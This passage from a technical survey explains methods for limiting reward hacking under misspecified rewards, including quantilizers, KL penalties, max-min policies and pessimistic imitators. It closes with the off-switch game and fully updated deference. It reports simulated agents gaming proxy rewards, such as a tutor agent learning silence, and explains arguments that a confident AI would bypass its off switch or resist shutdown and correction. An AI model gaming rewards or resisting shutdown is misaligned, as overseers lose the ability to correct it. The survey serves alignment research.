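Laidlaw and colleagues tested ORPO in the traffic simulator and four other settings. In a simulated pandemic, a policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy omits the political consequences. In glucose monitoring, the true reward is the patient's health, and the proxy rewards lower treatment costs. A robot that waters tomatoes gets extra proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the plants appear to be watered. In the language-model setting, a small reward model is the proxy and a larger one stands in for the true reward.

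The table shows each method's true reward at the penalty strength that worked best. Higher is better, and the scales differ between rows.

| Setting | Proxy alone | Reference policy | KL penalty on actions | ORPO | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −57,380 | −2,280 | −1,330 | −1,150 | −930 |
| Pandemic | −29.57 | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −599,000 | −72,600 | −73,400 | −47,600 | −43,400 |
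| Tomatoes | 2.35 | 5.86 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 9.16 | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tried |

In every case, ORPO did better than the reference policy, while optimizing the proxy alone did much worse. In glucose monitoring, ORPO achieved most of the possible improvement and the KL penalty achieved none. In the pandemic, ORPO achieved only about a ninth of what training on the true reward did, understandably, since the proxy contained nothing about political cost. These results make the method look somewhat better than it would be in practice, because picking the best penalty requires knowing the true reward.

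Liu, Sun and Zheng ran the max-min method in the same settings. Their reference policies have different scores from those above, so only comparisons within each table are reliable. The worst-case columns show standard deviations from the reference policy, which scores 0 under every candidate. These columns exclude states that the reference policy never visits.

| Setting | Assumed $r$ | True reward: reference | True reward: ORPO | True reward: max-min | Worst case: ORPO | Worst case: max-min |
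|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Glucose | 0.9 | −79,700 | −49,700 | −48,200 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 0.4 | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Language model | 0.4 | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

The max-min policy had the better worst case in all five settings, by a very large margin in two. It also beat the reference policy on the true reward in every setting, while ORPO did not in the pandemic setting. But ORPO earned a higher true reward than the max-min policy in three of the five settings, so the extra protection often meant giving up some of that reward. In the language-model setting, averaging five reward models raised the true reward only to 16.12.

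However, every worst-case score in the table is below 0, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that any of these policies improves on the reference policy, even though the max-min policies all did. The negative scores also mean that training did not produce the best policy for the max-min objective, because copying the reference policy would have scored 0.

### Choosing the correlation

The designer also has to choose $r$. Liu, Sun and Zheng tried values from 0.1 to 0.9 and looked for the best worst-case score, which they could compute without knowing the true reward. But that score depends on the assumed correlation. The traffic policy trained at 0.3 has a worst case of −2,795 if the correlation is really 0.1, and −22 if it is 0.9. Scoring each policy at its own $r$ therefore tends to favour high values, because they restrict the adversary more.

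The results depended heavily on this choice. In traffic, the max-min policy beat the reference policy on the true reward at 0.3 and 0.4, but at none of the other seven values. Across the four settings for which Liu, Sun and Zheng report every value, it beat the reference policy in 13 of 36 cases. In the other 23, the true reward fell below the threshold that Laidlaw and colleagues use to define reward hacking. ORPO beat the reference policy in 15 of 36 cases, although the penalties tested covered a narrow range that may not have suited it.

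Liu, Sun and Zheng attribute the poor results at low values of $r$ to excessive caution. That is probably not the whole explanation, since an extremely cautious policy would copy the reference policy and match its score. Errors in estimating $D$ or in training seem to me more likely causes than caution.

A designer could instead estimate $r$ by having experts judge the true reward for a sample of ordinary behaviour. With 30 independent judgements and a measured correlation of 0.5, a standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.17 to 0.73. Such a sample would also have a 74 percent chance of missing the shortcut that the reference policy takes 1 percent of the time. Liu, Sun and Zheng suggest returning instead to Savage's rule, though they have not yet tested this approach. For each possible $r$, the designer would compare a policy's worst-case score with the best achievable at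 that $r$, and pick the policy whose largest gap is smallest.

### Restricting the candidates to known features

Many reward functions in the candidate set are implausible, and guarding against them can make a policy needlessly cautious. Liu, Sun and Zheng therefore also tried a *linear* variant, in which every candidate is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. The adversary can change only the weights.

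When the candidates used the same features as the proxy, the linear variant's worst-case score was +0.20 in traffic and +0.65 in the pandemic, so it beat the reference policy under every candidate. Liu, Sun and Zheng then recalculated the worst case with the features of the true reward, which include commute time in traffic and political cost in the pandemic. The linear variant's scores fell to −0.12 in traffic and −0.17 in the pandemic, while the ordinary max-min policy's scores stayed at −0.06 and −1.11.

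The guarantee therefore no longer held once the true reward depended on something the designer had left out, the situation cautious methods are meant for. Even so, the linear variant achieved a higher true reward than the ordinary method in both settings (−675 against −750 in traffic, and −9.90 against −11.01 in the pandemic). The worst weights can also help a designer find flaws in the proxy. For the linear policy in the pandemic, the adversary put a weight of 0.97 on political cost, the feature missing from the proxy, but only because the experimenters had added that feature to the list.

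### Candidates within an angle of the proxy

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) define the candidate set without a reference policy. They treat a reward function as a vector, with one number for each action in each state, and remove the parts that don't affect how policies rank. The angle between two such vectors measures how much the reward functions disagree, and is zero only if they rank all policies in the same order. The candidates are all the reward functions of a given length within an angle $\theta$ of the proxy.

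The worst case again has a simple formula. Let $\eta$ be the vector of how often a policy takes each action in each state, $\eta_\parallel$ its component in the direction of the proxy, and $\eta_\perp$ the length of the rest. The best worst-case policy maximizes

$$\eta_\parallel-\tan\theta\;\eta_\perp.$$

If we set $r=\cos\theta$ and divide the max-min objective by $r$, we get $m-\tan\theta\,\sqrt{D-m^2}$, which has the same form. But the two methods measure a change in behaviour differently. $D$ gives a change more weight the rarer the behaviour is under the reference policy, whereas the angle treats all states alike. With the angle, the worst case in a new state is therefore bounded, and a robot may explore it. However, the designer must limit the proxy's error across every state, including those nobody has seen, and such a limit is much harder to justify than a correlation on ordinary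 behaviour.

Karwowski and colleagues tested a simpler method based on the same set of candidate goals. It optimizes the proxy as usual but stops early. As optimization continues, the gain in proxy reward per unit of change in behaviour typically shrinks. The method stops once this gain falls below $\sin\theta$ times the length of the proxy vector, because continuing would lower the reward under at least one candidate goal.

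In simulated environments with up to a few hundred states, ordinary optimization made the true reward rise and then fall in 19.3 percent of the experiments. Early stopping prevented the fall every time, but it also lost true reward, from an average of about 10 percent in randomly generated environments to 44 percent in a grid with a cliff along one edge. Most candidate rewards would have kept rising if the optimizer had continued, and the true reward was often one of them.

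The protection depends on $\theta$ being large enough. If it is too small, the result can be as bad as with no protection, while a value that is too large only makes the optimizer stop sooner than necessary. Karwowski and colleagues also describe a version that can continue after stopping. When the next step would be an improvement under some candidates but not others, the system requests a better estimate of the true reward and a smaller $\theta$, then continues. They prove that this process ends at the best policy for the true reward if someone can keep supplying estimates whose error shrinks towards zero.

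## The view that optimization itself should be limited

Early stopping relies on an estimated angle, just as the max-min method relies on an estimated correlation. Some researchers doubt that either estimate can describe the possible goals reliably, and would rather limit the search. A system tends to find whatever the description left out if it searches hard for the highest score, but rarely does if it settles for a fairly good action of a kind people ordinarily take.

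Demski argues for limiting optimization itself in *Robustness as a Path to AI Alignment*. He doubts that averaging over goals is safe, so he prefers methods with a guarantee against an adversary who can mislead the system about the goal by a limited amount. His example is the *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed in 2015.

A quantilizer starts from a reference policy, such as the probability that a person would take each action. It ranks the actions by proxy reward, keeps the highest-ranked ones that together make up a fraction $q$ of the probability, and picks one of these at random in proportion to their original probabilities. With $q = 1$, it copies the reference policy. As $q$ shrinks towards zero, it approaches a system that always takes the highest-scoring action the reference policy might take.

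Discarding the lower-ranked actions leaves a total probability of $q$, so the quantilizer has to divide the remaining probabilities by $q$ to make them add up to 1. No action can therefore become more than $1/q$ times as likely as before. If $c(a) \ge 0$ is the harm that action $a$ does, and $Q$ is the quantilizer's distribution, then

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\,c(a).$$

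Suppose one in a million of the reference policy's actions is disastrous, and $q$ is 1 percent. In the worst case, every disastrous action scores in the top 1 percent, and the quantilizer takes one of them once in 10,000 actions. A system that always took the highest-scoring action might cause a disaster every time.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. A randomly chosen apple is very likely to be fine, even if we can't be sure about any particular one.

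### A worst-case guarantee without a list of dangers

The bound holds for every possible harm function at once, so nobody has to say what the harm is. This makes the quantilizer a form of worst-case planning. Suppose the true reward is the proxy $r$ minus an unknown overestimate $c$, and the designer knows only that $c$ averages at most $k$ under the reference policy. The quantilizer's expected true reward is then at least

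$$\mathbb{E}_Q[r] - \frac{k}{q}.$$

The candidate set is now every reward function that the proxy overestimates by at most $k$ on average in ordinary behaviour. For this set, no policy has a better guarantee than a quantilizer, if the designer picks the right $q$. In the worst case, the whole overestimate falls on the action whose probability the policy has raised by the largest factor, so only that factor matters. If it can't exceed $1/q$, the best policy multiplies the probabilities of the highest-scoring actions by $1/q$ and never takes the others, as a quantilizer does.

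The formula also shows how to choose $q$. If the proxy scores of ordinary actions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the top fraction $q$ has an average score of $1 - q/2$, and the guarantee is highest at $q = \sqrt{2k}$.

| Average overestimate $k$ | Best $q$ | Guaranteed true reward | Guarantee from copying the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 20% | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| 0.005 | 10% | 0.90 | 0.495 |
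| 0.00005 | 1% | 0.99 | 0.50 |

The main idea of *soft optimization* is to tie the strength of the search to a measured limit on the proxy's error, so that a system with a better proxy may safely optimize harder. Designers could estimate that limit from human judgements of ordinary behaviour, much as they would estimate the correlation in the max-min method, if they kept the sample out of training. They might only need to specify a goal for a single task, rather than everything people value, because the system would avoid outcomes far from anything in its data. If the system has learned a range of plausible values for each action instead of a single score, the best policy may differ from a quantilizer by also leaving out the highest-scoring actions, where the estimates are least certain.

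A sample of judgements gives little information about rare disasters. If 1,000 judgements include no disasters, a designer can be 95 percent confident only that the rate is below about 0.3 percent, and a 1 percent quantilizer could raise a 0.3 percent rate to 30 percent. Without a tighter limit on this rate, the designer has to guess how low to set $q$. Demski asks what would make anyone stop lowering $q$ if the results keep improving, and *Embedded Agency* warns that performance may seem to improve right up to a sudden failure.

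### What the guarantee leaves out

The bound applies to benefits as well as harms. If the reference policy solves a difficult problem once in a billion attempts, a 1 percent quantilizer solves it at most once in ten million. A designer who wants results far beyond ordinary human performance needs a very small $q$, which loosens the bound on harm by the same factor.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, showed that the best method also depends on the direction of the proxy's errors. Quantilizers have the best guarantee when the amount by which the proxy can underestimate an action is limited. If only overestimates are limited, the best guarantee comes from either copying the demonstrations or optimizing the proxy fully. If neither error is limited, only copying has any guarantee. For example, suppose half of a person's actions do 1,000 units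 of good that the proxy misses, and the other half do 1,000 units of harm that it also misses. The person does no net harm, but a quantilizer with $q = 0.5$ might pick only from the harmful half. MIRI also acknowledges in *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to be very good or very bad.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed proxies. A car had to get out of a valley, but the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right, so an optimizer parked it on the right-hand hill. The proxy for a hopping robot rewarded leaning forward, and the optimizer made the robot lean until it fell over. In a pinball game, the optimizer scored points by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want.

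Quantilizers did better than the optimizer on all three tasks. But copying the human demonstrations also avoided the worst behaviour, and a quantilizer clearly beat copying only on the hopping task, with $q$ at 1 percent. On the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than copying. Carey had expected the best results in pinball, the only task where the guarantee applied. Pinball may have fallen short because of a lack of data, since the top 1 percent of its 380 games is about four games, compared with 38 for the hopping robot.

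Long sequences of decisions are a further problem. Suppose the reference policy types at random on a keyboard with 30 keys, and a quantilizer chooses each keystroke with $q = 1/30$. Every keystroke is within the bound, yet the quantilizer can type any text, including a command that wipes a disk. This wouldn't matter if the harms of individual keystrokes simply added up, but here the harm comes from their combination. Quantilizing whole plans keeps the original guarantee but makes optimization much weaker. For a plan of ten independent steps, an overall $q$ of 1 percent lets the system narrow its choice at each step only to about the top 63 percent.

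Finally, a quantilizer might solve its problem by building a maximizer. MIRI suggests that it would avoid this if such delegation is bizarre under the reference policy. Demski replies that in a world full of intelligent systems, the tools for building a maximizer would be readily available. Asking an AI agent to do a job is already ordinary behaviour, so a reference policy based on what people do today would offer less protection than one based on what people did in 2015.

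### The KL penalty

Language-model developers usually limit optimization with the KL penalty instead, which subtracts $\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ from the expected score. The best policy under this objective has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, we can rewrite the objective as $\beta \log Z - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. This is the Boltzmann optimizer from the railway example, with $k = 1/\beta$ and the reference policy as its starting point.

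*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, and the reward is the evidence that updates it. Without the penalty, the policy that maximizes reward would always give the highest-scoring answer, which is undesirable even if the reward is exactly right.

The next table applies the formula to a model with three possible answers, one of which the reward model badly overrates.

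| Answer | Score | Reference policy | $\beta = 2$ | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | Quantilizer, $q = 10\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 90% | 84% | 68% | 4% | 0% |
| Better | 1 | 9.9% | 15% | 20% | 3% | 99% |
| Overrated | 5 | 0.1% | 1% | 11% | 93% | 1% |

The quantilizer gives the overrated answer 1 percent of the time, no matter how high that answer scores. Under the KL penalty, the answer's weight grows exponentially with its score. At $\beta = 1$, raising the score from 5 to 10 would increase the answer's probability from 11 percent to 95 percent.

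A standard inequality shows when the penalty is enough. If $X$ is the amount by which the reward model overrates an answer, then for any policy

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[X] \;\le\; \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\big[e^{X/\beta}\big].$$

The KL penalty covers the first term on the right. The second depends on how often the reward model makes large errors on ordinary answers. If errors become rare quickly enough as their size grows, this term is finite, at least when $\beta$ isn't too small. Otherwise it is infinite, and the inequality guarantees nothing.

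### When large errors are not rare enough

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty can then fail completely. They call a distribution *heavy-tailed* if the probability of a value above $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $x$. Financial returns are a familiar example, whereas the bell curve is *light-tailed*.

With a heavy-tailed proxy reward, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence from the reference policy is as close to zero as we like. It does this by giving an extremely overrated answer on rare occasions. Suppose that under the reference policy the chance of a score above $t$ is $1/t^3$, and a new policy raises that chance to $10/t$. The average score goes up by about 15 whatever $t$ is, but the KL divergence shrinks toward zero as $t$ grows.

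| Threshold $t$ | Chance of a higher score, reference policy | Chance, new policy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in $10^{18}$ | 0.001% | 0.0003 |

In the last row, the policy behaves like the reference policy 99.999 percent of the time. If the true reward is light-tailed, its average can barely have risen, even though the proxy shows a large gain. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart". The term is a little misleading, because the theorem shows that optimization achieves nothing, not that it causes a disaster.

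If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, relaxing the penalty raises the true reward without limit, provided that the true reward has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues prove similar results for a system that picks at random among answers above some score, which is how a quantilizer works. With heavy-tailed errors, as the required score rises, the average true reward falls back to that of the reference policy, because an extremely high score is nearly always the result of one huge error and gives almost no information about the answer's quality. A quantilizer with a very small $q$ would therefore be no more useful than its reference policy, although the $1/q$ bound on harm would still hold.

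To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored tens of thousands of texts, some made of random tokens and some written by a language model. The scores looked light-tailed, though the result for one set of random texts was ambiguous. They also searched for texts that the larger model would overrate. The best one they found was so improbable that a policy using it 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35, while raising the average score by less than 0.03.

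This is reassuring about those two models, but the search covered a tiny part of more than $10^{2000}$ possible texts, and later reward models may differ. The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Suppose a reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly but makes large random errors on mediocre ones. The highest scores will then go almost entirely to mediocre answers, even if the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that some dependence of this kind explains why Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall, and they conclude that the KL penalty can't fully explain why training on human feedback has worked.

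A designer can rule out heavy tails by limiting the reward to a fixed range, but this may introduce a new error. A stock-trading agent whose reward is limited this way would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### Best-of-N with a gentler preference for high scores

Best-of-N sampling has a limit much like the quantilizer's, because no answer can become more than N times as likely as it was. But raising N to find better answers also makes overrated ones more likely to win. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out the consequences. If $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's typical error on ordinary answers, best-of-N falls short of a good comparison policy by at most roughly

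$$\frac{C}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. $C$ measures how far the comparison policy's answers are from what the reference policy usually produces. With $C = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the total is about 0.10 at $N = 10$, 0.02 at $N = 100$ and 0.10 again at $N = 10{,}000$. The lowest value that any method could guarantee is around 0.001.

Huang and colleagues reach that limit, up to a constant factor, with a penalty on the χ² divergence, the same measure that ORPO uses. The best policy under this penalty is

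$$\pi(y) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\max\!\Big(0,\; \frac{r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\Big),$$

with the cut-off $\lambda$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. An answer's weight now rises in a straight line with its score. In the three-answer example with $\beta = 0.1$, the overrated answer has a probability of 5 percent, and doubling its score to 10 raises this only to about 10 percent.

The method requires no extra training. It draws N answers to estimate the cut-off, then draws more and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. Since $\beta$ now controls the caution, a larger N only makes the result more accurate. On a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N grew, while the new method's accuracy levelled off.

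Block has since qualified the case for this method. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, point out that well-tuned best-of-N mostly did better than the χ² method in practice, either in quality or in the number of samples it needed. They judge answers by *win rate*, the probability that an answer is better than one from the reference policy, and prove that best-of-N with the right N is close to optimal by this standard, though it still deteriorates if N is too large. To prevent this, they pick at random from the top $1/M$ of answers, which is exactly a quantilizer with $q = 1/M$. This adds an error of at most about $M$ times the reward model's ordinary error, much as in Taylor's bound.

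Win rate is a reasonable standard for a chatbot, but it counts a slightly worse answer and a disastrous one as the same loss. We can therefore infer little from Sriraman and Block's result about rare, very harmful outcomes, which are the main reason to limit optimization.

Another criticism of the χ² method, made in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), is that it is too cautious because it rejects better answers that are only slightly unusual. The paper instead penalizes individual answers that look unfamiliar. Khalaf and colleagues study *soft best-of-N*, which picks among the N answers at random but favours those with higher scores. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests this method on models that control robots, with 75 candidate actions at a time. No single setting was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations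 under every type of scoring error, so the improvement was modest.

### When the reference policy is only a prediction

All these methods rely on the reference policy being safe. But for a language model, that policy is usually a network trained to predict what people write, and it may assign some probability to things no trusted person would do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that a capable agent can exploit this.

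Suppose a person would never take a certain action, but an imitator with limited data gives it a 1 percent chance. An agent that always takes this action has a KL divergence of only 4.6 from the imitator, while its divergence from the person is infinite. A quantilizer has the same weakness, since it could also take the action every time with $q$ at 1 percent.

Cohen and colleagues prove that more data doesn't solve this for an idealized imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about how the person behaves and gives more weight to shorter programs. For each hypothesis, there is another that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and then predicts that the person will maximize the reward. Both fit the existing data equally well, so their relative weight depends only on how much longer the second program is. If it is 20 bits longer, it has about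 a millionth of the weight, and an agent that waits for the event and then maximizes the reward has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most about 14 nats. This bound doesn't depend on the length of the agent's life. It increases with the amount of training data only because the simplest event that has yet to happen becomes more complicated, which happens extraordinarily slowly.

Nobody can run this idealized imitator, so Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a real language model, Mixtral. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation with a student, also played by Mixtral. They rewarded the agent more when the student's replies sounded more positive, and capped the agent's total KL divergence from the original model at 10 in some runs and 20 in others.

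The agent learned to say nothing, and the student then often said nothing either. The sentiment program gave empty replies a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few silent turns, because after those turns the original model also predicted silence. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it chose the original model's teacher in 85 percent of cases at a KL limit of 10 and in 89 percent at a limit of 20.

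A divergence of 10 corresponds to a quantilizer with $q$ at about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence, so the agent was probably further from real teachers than from the model of them. In longer conversations with the same total limit, silence was at least as common even though the average divergence per word was lower, so developers should watch the total. The experiment supports only part of the theory. It showed that the imitator couldn't rule out silence, which is a simple behaviour, but it did not show that high-reward behaviour is generally simple.

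As an alternative, Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator. It keeps every model of the person that remains reasonably plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. Suppose there are two plausible models:

| Action | First model | Second model | Average | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 75% | 60% |
| B | 10% | 15% | 12.5% | 10% |
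| C | 0% | 25% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | 30% |

An ordinary imitator would allow action C, and an agent could then make that action more likely. The pessimistic imitator rules out action C and assigns the leftover probability to asking a person for help. If one of the plausible models of the person is accurate, a limit on divergence from this imitator is at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from the person. Requests for help become rare over time.

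This is worst-case planning again, applied to what a trusted person would do instead of what the designer wants. Recorded behaviour is easier to collect than statements of everything people value, so the candidates may be easier to get right. But the guarantee still requires at least one candidate to be an accurate model, and nobody yet knows how to compute the imitator for a large system. Cohen and colleagues suggest approximating it with several trained networks, but they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the networks cover all the important possibilities.

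## The view that uncertainty only moves the problem

All the methods so far depend on something that designers must get roughly right, such as a set of candidates that includes the true reward or a limit on the proxy's error. Sceptics argue that this only moves the problem, because people who couldn't write down the goal may be no better at getting these right.

### When no candidate is right

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect inverse reward design to work only if the prior gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward, and they describe how Lavaland could violate this. Suppose the robot sees each terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, and every candidate reward is a weighted sum of the three. If lava is pure red, grass is pure green and the target is yellow, which is red plus green, then the target's reward must equal the lava's plus the grass's. With lava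 at −50 and the target at +1, grass would have to be worth +51, although the designer wants the robot to avoid it. No weights fit, so the true reward has zero probability whatever reward the designer writes.

This would matter less if the robot remained uncertain, but Bayes' rule only compares the candidates with one another, so the robot can become confident in a wrong one. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that carries a cup. The user pushes the arm down to keep the cup close to the table, but none of the robot's candidate goals involves that distance. Suppose there are ten possible pushes, and the robot starts with two equally likely candidates. One gives the user's push a probability of 3 percent, and the other gives it 2 percent. Both predict the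 push worse than a random guess would, yet each repetition multiplies the odds in favour of the first by 1.5. After 10 pushes the robot is 98 percent sure of the first candidate, and after 20 it is 99.97 percent sure.

In general, the probability moves to the candidate whose predictions are closest, by KL divergence, to what the person does. The robot that Mindermann and colleagues wrongly limited to linear goals became confident in this way. Acting on the closest candidate may still lead to something terrible in a new situation.

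Bobu and colleagues have the robot also estimate how well its candidates explain the person's behaviour. It does this by treating $\beta$, which measures how reliably people act on their goals, as unknown instead of fixing it in advance. At $\beta = 0$ the person pushes at random, so each of the ten pushes has a probability of 10 percent. Random pushing explains the user's push better than either candidate does, so the robot soon favours a $\beta$ near zero. All candidates then make nearly the same predictions, and further pushes barely change what the robot believes about the goal.

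They tested this on a robot arm, using both demonstrations and physical corrections, with promising results. They acknowledge that a robot may still find a tolerable explanation for each push and attribute to user error what is due to a gap in its own candidates. A richer set of candidates makes this more likely, and the robot then needs much more input to detect the problem. The check also needs input that concerns the missing feature, and users won't push a robot away from lava, for example, if the map has none.

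*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a simulated robot that receives orders, infers the person's preferences from them, and then decides whether to obey. When the robot's model of those preferences left out some of the features the person cared about, the robot obeyed less often than it should have, and could do worse than one that obeyed blindly. For example, a robot might be able to set a heater to low, medium or high, but assume that people want either as much heat as possible or as little as possible. Neither goal makes medium the best setting, so the robot would never follow an order to choose it.

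Irrelevant extra features had a milder effect, making the robot more obedient but still better than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few. They also found a way to detect missing features. If the robot's estimate of the goal is the one that best explains the orders, then a robot with the right features should almost always agree with a person's first order. The robot obeys for ten rounds while it checks how often it would have agreed, and keeps obeying if it would not have agreed almost every time. In simulation, this improved the results when features were missing and did no harm otherwise.

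### Why behaviour does not settle what a person wants

A larger set of candidate goals makes the candidates harder to tell apart, and watching people more closely may not help. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$. If Alice packs a salad every morning and orders cake every evening, the observer sees those choices but not the reward and biases that produced them.

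| Explanation | What she wants in the morning | What she wants in the evening |
|---|---|---|
| She always does what she wants | Salad | Cake |
| She always does the opposite of what she wants | Cake | Salad |
| She acts from habit, whatever she wants | Nothing in particular | Nothing in particular |
| She does what she wants until she gets tired | Salad | Salad |

All four explanations fit her behaviour perfectly, but an assistant that orders her dinner should choose cake under the first and salad under the second or fourth. Any reward function fits, because we can pair it with a planner that ignores rewards and produces exactly her behaviour.

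Some ambiguity about rewards disappears once an observer has seen a person in enough different environments. This kind does not, since Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. The possible loss is large. If $R$ and its opposite, $-R$, both remain possible, then the regrets of any policy under the two add up to

$$\big(\max V - V(\pi)\big) + \big(V(\pi) - \min V\big) = \max V - \min V,$$

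where $V$ is the expected reward under $R$. The right-hand side is the largest regret possible under $R$, so every policy has at least half of that regret under one of the two.

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes a planner and a reward. Any pair that explains Alice's behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it. The habit explanation contains that information and almost nothing else, so it is close to the simplest possible. The tiredness explanation has to specify how tiredness affects her and by how much. Real biases involve many such details. For example, in one experiment, irrelevant numbers affected what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

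Simplicity also can't distinguish a sensible explanation from its reverse. If one explanation is that a person wants $R$ and has planner $p$, adding two minus signs gives another, in which the person wants $-R$ and plans in the opposite way. Armstrong and Mindermann prove these results for any programming language in which such operations are short. They only conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the habit explanation, and they support this by pointing out how often people disagree about what is rational.

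People nevertheless judge one another's wishes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share *normative assumptions*, meaning beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, which they can't have learned from observing behaviour alone. An AI system would need similar assumptions. Inverse reward design, for example, assumes that designers usually choose formulas that serve their goals. Goal inference is therefore still possible under the theorem, but more data can't correct a bad assumption about how people err.

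*The Specification Trap* (2025) goes further and argues that being unsure which utility function a person has is different from being unsure whether she has one. If some values have no common scale, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin held, every candidate utility function is wrong. An approximation might still be good enough for a limited task such as ordering dinner, but it is harder to rely on when the agent has wide powers.

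### Deferring until there is nothing left to learn

Designers who expect to get the candidates wrong want a system that lets them correct it. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues at MIRI introduced the term *corrigible* for such a system. Russell and his colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, hope to get this property from *assistance games*, in which a robot is designed to maximize a person's reward function, starts out uncertain about what that function is, and learns about it from what the person does.

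*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses the simplest case. A robot can take an action at once, switch itself off for a reward of 0, or propose the action and wait while a human decides whether to switch the robot off. Suppose the action is worth 10 if it is what the human wants and −20 if it is harmful.

| Chance that the action is harmful | Act at once | Wait, if the human never errs | Wait, if the human errs 5% of the time |
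|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.0 | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| 0% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.5 |

A human who never errs stops the action only when it is harmful, so the robot can't lose by waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this in general, and show that the robot strictly prefers to wait if it considers both good and bad outcomes possible. But this incentive shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. With the fallible human, the robot prefers to bypass the switch once the chance of harm falls below about 2.6 percent. That can be reasonable, for example when a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool and the toddler could switch it off. Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot less certain than the evidence warrants, because this makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

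The robot could also disable the switch, find out in some other way whether the action is harmful, and take it only if it is not, but the game leaves out this option. If the robot's investigation is reliable, the option is worth 8 in the first row, compared with 7.4 for deferring to the fallible human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention this omission as a limitation of their model.

MIRI's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this view into a general objection. An AI that is unsure which of several goals is right may accept shutdown if it expects people to pursue the right one fairly well on their own. But it would usually do better by studying people until it can learn no more, and then optimizing for what it has learned. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown now. Permanent uncertainty doesn't help, because an AI that averages over the possible goals would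 then just optimize the mean reward. The AI would also resist changes to its learning rule, for the same reason that an ordinary optimizer resists changes to its goal.

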